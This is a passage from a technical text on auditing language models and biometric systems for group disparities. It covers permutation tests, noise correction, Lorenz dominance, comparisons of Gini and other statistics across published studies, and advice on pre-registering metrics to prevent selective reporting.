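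This test does not require normal errors or equal noise across profiles, but it cannot test the average range. If one profile's scores are 90, 88, 85, 85, 84 and 80, the range is 10 points whichever group has which score. Shuffling the group labels leaves every profile's range unchanged, so every shuffle gives the same average range as the observed data and the p-value is always 1. The same problem affects any statistic that satisfies anonymity if the auditor calculates it within each profile and then averages. The auditor can instead average each group's scores over all the profiles, then calculate the disparity between the group averages, which does change when the labels are shuffled. Morla and colleagues used the gap between the highest and lowest group averages.

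The two methods gave different results. The table shows every combination that passed either test, with p-values adjusted for the 34 tests. To pass the first test, the ratio's whole 95 per cent interval had to be above 1. That test excludes the Llama combinations whose noise floor was zero or near zero, because their ratios mean little.

| Model and task | Instruction | Average range | Range ÷ noise floor | Adjusted p-value from shuffling |
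|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, hiring | Decide directly | 5.6 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring | Decide directly | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring | Imagine a panel | 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring | Imagine a panel | 5.1 | 0.90 | 0.042 |
| Llama, hiring | Reason first | 2.2 | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending | May request information | 1.1 | 2.40 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, one group tended to score slightly lower across profiles. The difference was too small to widen the range for a typical profile but consistent enough to appear in the averages. In the last two rows, the scores varied more than they did across repeated runs, but no group consistently scored higher. The model may have responded to particular names rather than to the groups they suggest, although Llama's very low noise makes both ratios unreliable.

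Eleven combinations, including Llama in hiring when it decided directly, had ratios with intervals entirely below 1. A group effect should widen the range, not narrow it, so the noise floor was probably too high in those cases, which is a reason to trust the permutation test more than the ratio.

White men had the lowest average score in all four significant results. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on the 100-point scale. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50 per cent of the applications with White men's names and 65 per cent of those with Black women's names.

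This finding calls for caution. The permutation test shows that the labels matter, but it does not test which group is lowest. Between three and six results were significant, depending on how strictly the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Haiku's largest difference, which narrowly missed significance, had Black men lowest instead. However, White men's names also came last when Morla and colleagues pooled the results for twelve profiles they added later. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models on profiles from the same benchmark and found ratings 0.047 points higher for Black applicants than for White ones on a five-point scale. That difference was in the same direction, but it was also not significant after correction. A very small preference against White men's names in hiring seems more likely than not, at least for some models.

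### Shuffling across eight languages

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) used shuffling to measure how much of a range is due to chance. The study asked 24 models for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. A control set contained requests that models might refuse for other reasons. There were 768 requests in all, each in eight languages, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

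For each model, the researchers calculated the odds ratio between the language with the most refusals and the one with the fewest. Picking the two extremes out of eight languages makes this ratio larger than 1 even if language has no effect, so they shuffled the language labels at random and recalculated the ratio to estimate its value by chance. The observed ratios averaged between 1.48 and 1.99 times their chance values, depending on the type of request, and all were significant. This check did not require repeated runs, and each model answered each request only once per language.

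The result depends on calculating the statistic separately for each model. When Martorell and colleagues averaged refusal rates over the models, the eight languages differed by at most 5 percentage points for any type of request. The order of the languages by refusal rate varied greatly between models, so averaging cancelled out most of the differences that a user of a single model would experience.

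Shuffling can rule out chance, but not every other explanation. Only AI assistants checked the translations, and some apparent refusals in less common languages may come from a model's limited ability in those languages.

Martorell and colleagues also split each model's range of refusal rates into the part expected by chance and the excess. The excess can understate the true range. Suppose two groups' true rates are 30 points apart and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. The observed gap will average almost exactly 30, because noise rarely changes which group is ahead. If the true rates were equal, the expected gap would be 4.5 points, but subtracting that here would give 25.5.

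### Which statistics are easiest to correct

Noise adds the same amount to the variance whether the true disparity is large or small, but the amount it adds to statistics that use extremes or absolute differences depends on the true rates, which the auditor doesn't know.

| Statistic | Average effect of noise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Signed difference between two groups chosen in advance | None | None needed |
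| Variance | Rises by the average sampling variance | Subtract it |
| Standard deviation | Rises | Take the square root of the corrected variance |
| Coefficient of variation, generalised entropy with α = 2 | Rises | Use the corrected variance, unless the average is near zero |
| Mean absolute deviation, Gini coefficient | Rises, mainly when groups are close together | Compare with shuffled labels |
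| Gap, largest deviation, impact ratio | Shows more disparity, mainly when many groups are close to the extremes | Compare with shuffled labels, or measure on new outputs |
| Lowest rate | Falls | Measure on new outputs |

Measuring on new outputs means using half the data to identify the highest and lowest groups and the other half to estimate the difference between them. If all six groups are equal, the expected difference in the second half is zero. If the groups chosen from the first half are the wrong ones, the estimate will be too small on average.

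An auditor who prefers the Gini coefficient for the axioms it satisfies could use the coefficient of variation instead. It also satisfies the strict transfer principle and scale invariance, and it is easier to correct for noise. The variance is not scale invariant, but it may be the better estimate when the average rate is low and uncertain, because it does not require dividing by that rate.

The signed difference fails anonymity and ignores all but two groups. It is still the best estimate available when the auditor has few outputs and a specific concern, such as whether a hiring model marks down Black women. It needs no correction, and it shows which group is behind. These advantages hold only if the auditor chooses the two groups before seeing the results, because picking the two extremes afterwards gives the gap again.

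### Planning and running the audit

The auditor should first fix the list of groups, the outcome, the statistic, the main test and the smallest disparity that would matter, then run a pilot that repeats identical prompts at the settings users will have. A pilot at temperature zero can mislead if the deployed model uses a higher temperature. If changing a name raises the probability of approval from 49 to 51 per cent, it would flip every decision at temperature zero, but only about one in fifty at a temperature where the model approves at those rates. The pilot also needs enough cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated the disagreement between identical runs at 13.6 per cent with four patients and 8.7 per cent with sixteen.

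The pilot's results determine how many cases the audit needs. To keep the gap expected by chance down to g, the number of outputs per group is approximately

n = (c ÷ g)² × p(1 − p)

Here c is 2.06 for four groups, 2.53 for six and 2.85 for eight, and both p and g are fractions. With six groups and a rate of 80 per cent, keeping the chance gap to 5 points requires about 410 outputs per group, and keeping it to 2 points requires about 2,600. In a matched set where identical runs disagree 10 per cent of the time, these numbers fall to about 130 and 800. A real disparity has to be clearly larger than g to be distinguished from chance.

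Morla and colleagues simulated how often their permutation test would detect a shift in one group's scores equal to half the standard deviation between repeated runs. The test detected the shift 66 per cent of the time with 24 matched sets and two runs of each prompt, and 97 per cent of the time with either 36 sets and three runs or about 50 sets and two runs. They recommend 36 sets and three runs because the third run also gives a better estimate of the noise. For six groups, this design requires 648 calls to the model.

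While collecting the data, the auditor should mix the groups' prompts in random order and vary only the signal of group membership. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to discard part of a pilot because one group's prompt contained extra wording, added after the model declined the first version.

The analysis can start with the permutation test on the group averages, adjusted for the number of tests, and then report the corrected variance alongside the signed differences. The interval should come from resampling whole matched sets, because several answers about one profile are not independent evidence. Resampling adds more noise here too, which the auditor has to subtract, using the disagreement between repeated runs instead of the formula for independent cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) similarly compares each estimate with the models' noise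 on repeated runs and resamples whole cases. In a very large audit, the size of the effect matters more than the p-value, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Elbouanani and colleagues, with 1.9 billion data points, report both for this reason.

If the test finds nothing, the auditor should report how large a disparity the data can rule out. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but at 0.10 the interval included zero. They also set a margin of 0.067 places in a ranking of four candidates, the largest penalty reported in an earlier study. In hiring, after adding 12,000 ranked places to the data, they could rule out a penalty above 0.052. In lending and triage they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232, so a penalty as large as the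 published one remained possible in both.

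## Comparing models and testing whether their ranking depends on the statistic

An auditor can sometimes establish that one model treats groups more equally than another without choosing a formula. The method uses the Lorenz curve, which Max Lorenz developed in 1905 to show how unequally a population shares its wealth. To draw one for a model, the auditor lists the groups from the lowest rate to the highest and adds up the rates along the way. With the rates in that order, the height of the curve after the first j of K groups is

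L(j ÷ K) = (y₁ + … + yⱼ) ÷ (y₁ + … + y_K)

The horizontal axis is the share of groups counted so far, and the vertical axis is their share of the sum of all the group rates. If every group has the same rate, the curve is a diagonal line. Otherwise it lies below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between the two.

| Groups counted, from the lowest rate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
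| 25% | 21.9% | 21.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 50% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 50% |
| 75% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 75% |

Model A's curve is never below model B's, and it is above B's at the halfway point. Economists call this Lorenz dominance. Anthony Atkinson proved in 1970 that when two distributions have the same average and their curves don't cross, every welfare function that gives more weight to gains lower down has a higher value for the distribution with the higher curve. Later economists extended the result to inequality indices. If one curve dominates another, every index that satisfies anonymity, replication invariance, scale invariance and the strict transfer principle will show less inequality for the distribution with the dominant curve. If the curves cross, some of these indices will give different rankings.

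This holds for A and B because a single transfer of ten points turns B's rates into A's, so the transfer principle requires inequality to fall. Whenever one curve dominates another and the averages are equal, a series of such transfers leads from the lower curve to the higher. If the averages differ, scale invariance allows the auditor to multiply one model's rates by a constant so that the averages match.

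In the table, D dominates A, A dominates B, and B dominates C. The Gini coefficient, the coefficient of variation, the Theil index and the Atkinson index at any positive level of aversion must therefore all rank the four models in that order. The impact ratio satisfies only the weak transfer principle, so it can produce a tie, as it does for A and B, but can't reverse the order. With two groups, each curve has only one point between its ends, so two curves can't cross.

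Even when one model dominates another, the auditor still has to choose between differences and ratios, and between successes and failures. If the auditor counts failures, C's curve passes through 23.5, 48.5 and 73.5 per cent and A's through 12.5, 37.5 and 62.5, so C dominates A. The curve for absolute statistics adds up each group's distance from the average. It is at −10 points for A and −5 for C at all three steps, so C dominates there too.

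Another version, from Anthony Shorrocks, adds up the rates themselves. A's running totals are 70, 150, 230 and 320, and D's are 70, 140, 210 and 280. A's total is never lower than D's, so no welfare function that rises with every group's rate and satisfies the transfer principle can give D a higher score than A.

### When the curves cross

Suppose model E has group rates of 98, 74, 74 and 74 per cent. Its average is 80 per cent, the same as A's and B's. E's curve starts at 23.1 per cent, above A's, because E's lowest rate is higher. By the halfway point, E's curve is at 46.3 per cent, below A's.

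| Statistic | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (points) | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Mean absolute deviation (points) | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 7.1 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| Lowest rate (%) | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| Equivalent equal rate, inequality aversion of 20 (%) | 74.7 | 72.6 | 75.1 |

A ranks above E on the gap, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient. E ranks above A on the lowest rate, and on Atkinson's equivalent equal rate once inequality aversion passes about 16.5. That is very high compared with an estimate of 10.95 for the English public's aversion to health inequality, at which A would still rank higher. Someone who prefers E has to care almost entirely about the group with the lowest rate, or think that one group's unusually good treatment is less objectionable than one group's unusually bad treatment.

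B and E are closer, and their ranking depends on the index. The Gini coefficient is lower for E, while the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation are lower for B. Both of the latter square each group's distance from the average, so E's one distant group, 18 points above the average, contributes 324 to the sum of squares, compared with 100 for each group under B. The Gini coefficient uses unsquared differences, so a single outlying group affects it less.

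Two models' Lorenz curves are more likely to cross as the number of groups grows, because there are more points at which they can do so. *DiSCo* includes Lorenz curves for its six models, and in every case the less-chosen half of the cultures receives under 30 per cent of the model's choices. A lower Gini coefficient doesn't prove that one of these models dominates another, so a reader has to check whether their curves cross.

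### Seven language models and six columns

Few studies have calculated several disparity statistics for the same language models. Jian and colleagues did so for nine models and found that the same model was most even on every statistic, but the least even model depended on the statistic. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of results in *DEPART*. They tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Nine benchmarks test understanding and knowledge, and six test reasoning. The researchers calculated each statistic across languages for each model and benchmark, then averaged each model's results separately for the two kinds of benchmark.

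The tables rank the models on each result, with 1 as the best. The ranks are based on the published numbers rather than the bold type in the original table, which does not always mark the best value.

| Understanding | Average score | Gini | Coefficient of variation | Gap ÷ average | Gap ÷ standard deviation | Sen's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sarvam-105B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
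| Aya Expanse 32B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 6= | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 6 | 6= | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Sarvam-30B | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

| Reasoning | Average score | Gini | Coefficient of variation | Gap ÷ average | Gap ÷ standard deviation | Sen's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
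| Sarvam-105B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Sarvam-30B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

On reasoning, Qwen3.5-122B has the third-lowest Gini coefficient, 0.119, but the highest coefficient of variation, 0.290. It also ranks first by Sen's index, which multiplies the average by one minus the Gini coefficient. Switching from the Gini coefficient to the coefficient of variation reverses the order of four of the 21 pairs of models, and all four pairs include Qwen3.5-122B.

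A likely explanation is that the model has a few languages far from the rest, as E has one group far from the rest. Its highest- and lowest-scoring languages are 3.6 standard deviations apart on average, the most of any model. A further clue is that Sen's index subtracts only 0.045 from the model's average score for inequality. If the model's Gini coefficient had been the same on all six benchmarks, the loss would have been 0.647 × 0.119, or 0.077. The smaller loss means that its inequality was greatest on benchmarks where its average was low. Relative statistics magnify differences on those benchmarks because they divide by the average, but the same benchmarks contribute little to Sen's index.

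Sarvam-30B has the second-lowest coefficient of variation on understanding, 0.153, but the lowest value of Sen's index, 0.325. Its index is low because its average score is only 0.354. Even with perfect equality, its index would equal that average, which is still below the next-worst model's index of 0.368. Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing earns some marks in every language, so a weak model can easily have similar scores across languages. On understanding, Sen's index ranks all seven models in the same order as the average score does.

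The Gini coefficients and coefficients of variation for understanding can't both follow their stated formulas on the same scores. For any list of rates, the coefficient of variation is at least √3 (about 1.73) times the Gini coefficient, and the same holds for averages over the same benchmarks. The reasoning results satisfy this limit, but all seven understanding results violate it. For example, Qwen3.5-122B's Gini coefficient of 0.064 would require a coefficient of variation of at least 0.111, but the table lists 0.099. The changes in rank between the two columns on understanding are therefore weak evidence that the ranking depends on the statistic.

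The gap divided by the standard deviation should not count as a disparity statistic. It is 2.8 for model A and 2.0 for model B, so B appears more equal, which violates even the weak transfer principle. It is also unchanged by scaling or translation, so it describes the shape of a distribution and not its size.

Uppadhyay and colleagues also object to single-number summaries, because even the model with the lowest Gini coefficient has a gap of about a third of its average score and no index identifies the cause of a gap. Their tests show that languages rank similarly in difficulty across models. However, they attribute 46 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores to particular combinations of model and benchmark, so a single ranking of models for multilingual reasoning would be unreliable whichever statistic an auditor used.

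The design of an audit can change rankings just as much. Gan and colleagues drew 10,000 small audits from their stereotype data, each with 200 responses per model, and scored them all with the same formula. They then compared each audit's ranking of eight models with the ranking in the full data. On average, 20.6 per cent of model pairs came out in the wrong order when all 200 responses used one prompt template, compared with 4.8 per cent when the responses came from random combinations of template and statement.

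### Face and voice recognition

Biometric researchers have compared disparity statistics on many more systems. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, copied out the error rates of 126 algorithms for eight demographic groups from a 2019 NIST report. They calculated three scores, each of which combines false matches and false non-matches with a weight w:

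difference score = 1 − [w × gap in false match rates + (1 − w) × gap in false non-match rates]

ratio score = (highest ÷ lowest false match rate)^w × (highest ÷ lowest false non-match rate)^(1 − w)

Gini score = w × Gini of false match rates + (1 − w) × Gini of false non-match rates

The Idiap Research Institute proposed the difference score, and NIST proposed the ratio score. Howard and colleagues proposed the Gini score, multiplying each Gini coefficient by K/(K − 1) so that its maximum is 1.

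With equal weights, over 95 per cent of the difference scores fell between 0.9 and 1, where 1 means perfect equality. False match rates are so small that even a large relative disparity in them barely changes the score, and they contributed half of the typical disparity only when their weight reached 0.99. A user who set the weight at 0.5, assuming this counted both errors equally, would rank the algorithms almost entirely by false non-matches.

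The ratio score avoids this problem, and at equal weights it ranged from 2.4 to 26.4. However, it has no upper limit and can't be calculated if any group has no errors. The Gini score ranged from 0.165 to 0.618 and can be calculated as long as at least one group has errors.

Howard and colleagues point out that someone could manipulate the Gini score by merging groups. Three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a corrected Gini coefficient of 0.25, but combining the first two gives 10 and 10, which lowers the coefficient to zero. This happens because error counts add when groups merge. If the numbers were error rates in groups of equal size, the merged group would have a rate of 5, and the coefficient would rise to 0.33. Merging can hide a disparity in rates only when the merged groups have different rates.

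They judged the scores by three practical criteria: whether both kinds of error contribute sensibly, whether the scale has clear reference points, and whether the score is defined when a group has no errors. Only the Gini score met all three. This makes it convenient, but the criteria don't address the moral choice between absolute and relative measures.

Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*, repeated the exercise for five speaker recognition systems, with 72 speakers of nine nationalities. When they set each system's overall false match rate at 0.1 per cent, they could calculate the ratio score for only one. Over a range of settings, they could calculate it in 8.6 per cent of cases, and it reached values as high as 200. They too preferred the Gini score, which rated the least accurate system, ResNetSE34L, as the fairest.

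They describe this as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but their published error rates suggest that much of the apparent trade-off comes from the statistic. The table compares ResNetSE34L with ERes2Net, the most accurate system, with each set so that its two overall error rates are equal. The Gini coefficients include the same correction for the number of groups.

| Result across nine nationalities | ERes2Net | ResNetSE34L |
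|---|---|---|
| Average false match rate | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Gap in false match rates (points) | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Gini of false match rates | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Average false non-match rate | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gap in false non-match rates (points) | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Gini of false non-match rates | 0.51 | 0.41 |

For both kinds of error, ResNetSE34L has the better Gini coefficient but ERes2Net has the smaller gap. At these settings, ERes2Net's error rates are at least as low as ResNetSE34L's for every nationality. ResNetSE34L has the better Gini coefficient only because its gaps, though larger, are small relative to its much higher average error. The exact rates are uncertain with eight speakers per nationality, but a buyer who relied on the Gini coefficient would choose the system that works worse for almost everyone.

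Howard and colleagues offer a way to prevent such mistakes. They plotted the overall false non-match rate of 126 algorithms against their Gini scores and kept the nine that no other algorithm beat on both. The most accurate of the nine had an error rate of about 0.22 per cent and a Gini score of 0.54, while another had an error rate of 0.38 per cent and a score of 0.37. A buyer still has to choose from this shortlist, and a different disparity statistic could produce a different one.

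### Families of metrics in language processing

The choice of formula can also mislead when two studies use different numbers of groups. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing and sorted 22 of the 26 metrics that met its criteria into three families. Pairwise metrics compare groups two at a time and combine the differences. Background metrics compare each group with a reference, such as the whole dataset or a privileged group. Multi-group metrics, such as the range and the standard deviation, use all the groups' scores at once.

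Three of the metrics grew with the number of groups because of their definitions. Two added up each group's distance from the overall error rate without dividing the total. The third added up the differences between all pairs but divided by the number of groups instead of the number of pairs. For A's success rates, that formula gives 60 ÷ 4, or 15 points. If the auditor splits every group into two halves with identical rates, it gives 240 ÷ 8, or 30 points. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 10 points before the split and 8.6 after it, so the result still changes, but much less.

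Czarnowska and colleagues then applied the metrics to two sentiment classifiers and a system that finds names in text. All three used RoBERTa, a much older kind of language model than today's chatbots. The choice of group rate affected the results most. For one classifier, a metric based on false negatives showed a marked disparity for sentences that mentioned cisgender people, while the same formula applied to false positives showed none. The formula for combining the rates also affected the results, since ratios exaggerated small differences when both error rates were low, and averaging over many groups understated a problem that affected only a few.

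Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models and found no reliable correlation between bias in the models' internal representations of words and bias in the tasks they performed. A better disparity statistic can't correct for group rates that measure the wrong kind of bias.

### A case where the measures mostly agreed

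The best evidence that the choice of statistic matters less than these examples suggest comes from public health. Vidaletti, Cata-Preta and colleagues (2023), in *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition*, studied 316 ethnic or language groups in 59 low- and middle-income countries. They used six measures of inequality: the average difference from the national mean and the average ratio to it, each with and without population weights, and the difference and ratio between the best and worst groups. They calculated the absolute and relative change in each measure between two surveys, which made 12 combinations.

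The researchers judged that the 12 measures led to "highly comparable results" within each health outcome. Most of the correlations between them were moderate or strong. The choice of outcome affected the results far more than the choice of measure. Countries where ethnic inequality in stunted growth was falling fastest tended to do worse on inequality in access to health services, with a correlation of −0.46. Nigeria was among the worst performers on stunting and child mortality and among the best on health services.

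This evidence is useful, but the 12 combinations are not independent tests. Expressing a change in absolute or relative terms made little difference to any one measure, with correlations of about 0.8 or higher. Measures that differed more from each other agreed less closely. For health services, the weighted average difference and the ratio of best to worst had a correlation of 0.12 to 0.33, depending on how the researchers expressed the changes.

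Absolute and relative measures can also rank countries similarly while moving in opposite directions. For child mortality, changes in the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, yet absolute inequality fell in most countries while relative inequality rose in most. Vidaletti and colleagues therefore recommend examining both. They studied changes over time in whole countries, and nobody has done a comparable study of successive versions of many language models.

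### Choosing the statistic after seeing the results

When statistics disagree, a developer can calculate several and publish only the most flattering one. The developers of A, C and E could each advertise their model as the fairest of the three, because A has the lowest Gini coefficient, C has the smallest gap and E has the highest worst-group score. Each claim would be true, but a buyer who saw only one would learn very little.

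Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They distinguish searching for a convenient metric from keeping the metric fixed and searching for convenient groups. Unlike p-hackers, people doing either search may want a null result instead of a significant one, because a company may want to show that it found no discrimination.

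They demonstrated both on US survey data about patients' use of health care. Four of 12 metrics suggested that a classifier was biased against White people, and the other eight suggested bias against Black people. Most of these metrics differ in which rates they compare, such as overall errors or favourable predictions, rather than in the formula they apply to those rates. The example therefore shows how much freedom an auditor has in choosing the outcome. An auditor who could change only the disparity statistic would have less freedom.

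The data contained 134 yes-or-no characteristics on which someone could have compared groups. One racial difference was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After correction for 134 tests, the interval included zero. The correction protects against an accuser who searches for a disparity, but a company could also use it to hide one by testing many irrelevant characteristics alongside race. An auditor who had specified in advance that race would be the only test would not need to correct for the other 133.

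Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, showed that someone can manipulate a score without changing the formula. They trained classifiers to predict who has public health insurance, using 61,440 combinations of design choices. They then evaluated each classifier in 28 ways, varying whether to merge all racial minorities into one group, whether to leave out some groups, and which part of the population to test. The statistic was always the largest gap between any two groups in either true or false positive rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

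For 94.5 per cent of the classifiers, the score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. One fairly typical classifier scored 0.64 when the researchers kept all the groups and the full test data, but a perfect 0 under other choices. Part of this range is probably due to chance, because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01 per cent of the data, and a gap can depend entirely on a handful of people in a group that small. The finding is still worrying, because a developer could exploit chance variation as easily as a real difference.

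### What to publish

Fixing the statistic beforehand prevents developers from choosing a flattering one later. Meding and Hagendorff recommend registering the plan before collecting data, as medical researchers do with trials. The plan should give a reason for the statistic and also fix the exclusions, mergers and weights, because a developer could otherwise still adjust them. A developer who has already tested the model privately can choose a favourable plan and then register it, so registration works best when an outside auditor writes the plan.

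The auditor should also publish every group's rate and the number of outputs behind it. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer, draw the Lorenz curves and check whether they cross. They can also find errors, such as the impossible combination of indices in the *DEPART* results. The auditor should report rates for the finest groups named in the plan, because readers can't separate groups that were merged before publication.

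Publishing every rate does not require publishing every statistic that can be computed from the rates. Czarnowska and colleagues advise against reporting all metrics, and suggest choosing a few that suit the question and reporting all of those, whether or not they reveal bias. Meding and Hagendorff worry that a long list of contradictory metrics makes fairness look like a matter of taste. Registering one main statistic and publishing the full rates beside it avoids both selective reporting and a long list of conflicting results.

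For audits across languages, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recommends reporting the observed gap together with the average gap after shuffling the language labels. Someone who prefers a statistic that uses every language can report the corrected variance instead.

An auditor who ranks models can also report a range of ranks for each model. Simson and colleagues propose running every reasonable combination of choices and publishing all the results, which they call a multiverse analysis. The same approach works for disparity statistics. The auditor names a few defensible statistics in advance, ranks the models by each, and reports each model's best and worst rank. The table shows these ranks for the *DEPART* reasoning results, using the Gini coefficient, the coefficient of variation and the gap divided by the average.

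| Model | Range of ranks |
|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3–4 |
| Sarvam-30B | 4–5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5–6 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 5–7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3–7 |

A buyer who wants the model that performs most evenly on reasoning, out of those compared here, can choose Sarvam-105B without deciding among the three statistics. The range for Qwen3.5-122B is a reason to check its scores for each language and benchmark. All three statistics are relative, so the table doesn't compare the models on absolute gaps.

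The list of statistics has to be short and justified, because a poor statistic can make a clear result look uncertain. Qwen3.5-122B ranks first on understanding by all three statistics, but adding the gap divided by the standard deviation would widen its range of ranks to 1–4. These ranges leave out sampling error. To include it, the auditor can resample the test cases, recalculate each statistic with its correction for noise, and report how often each model ranks ahead of each of the others.
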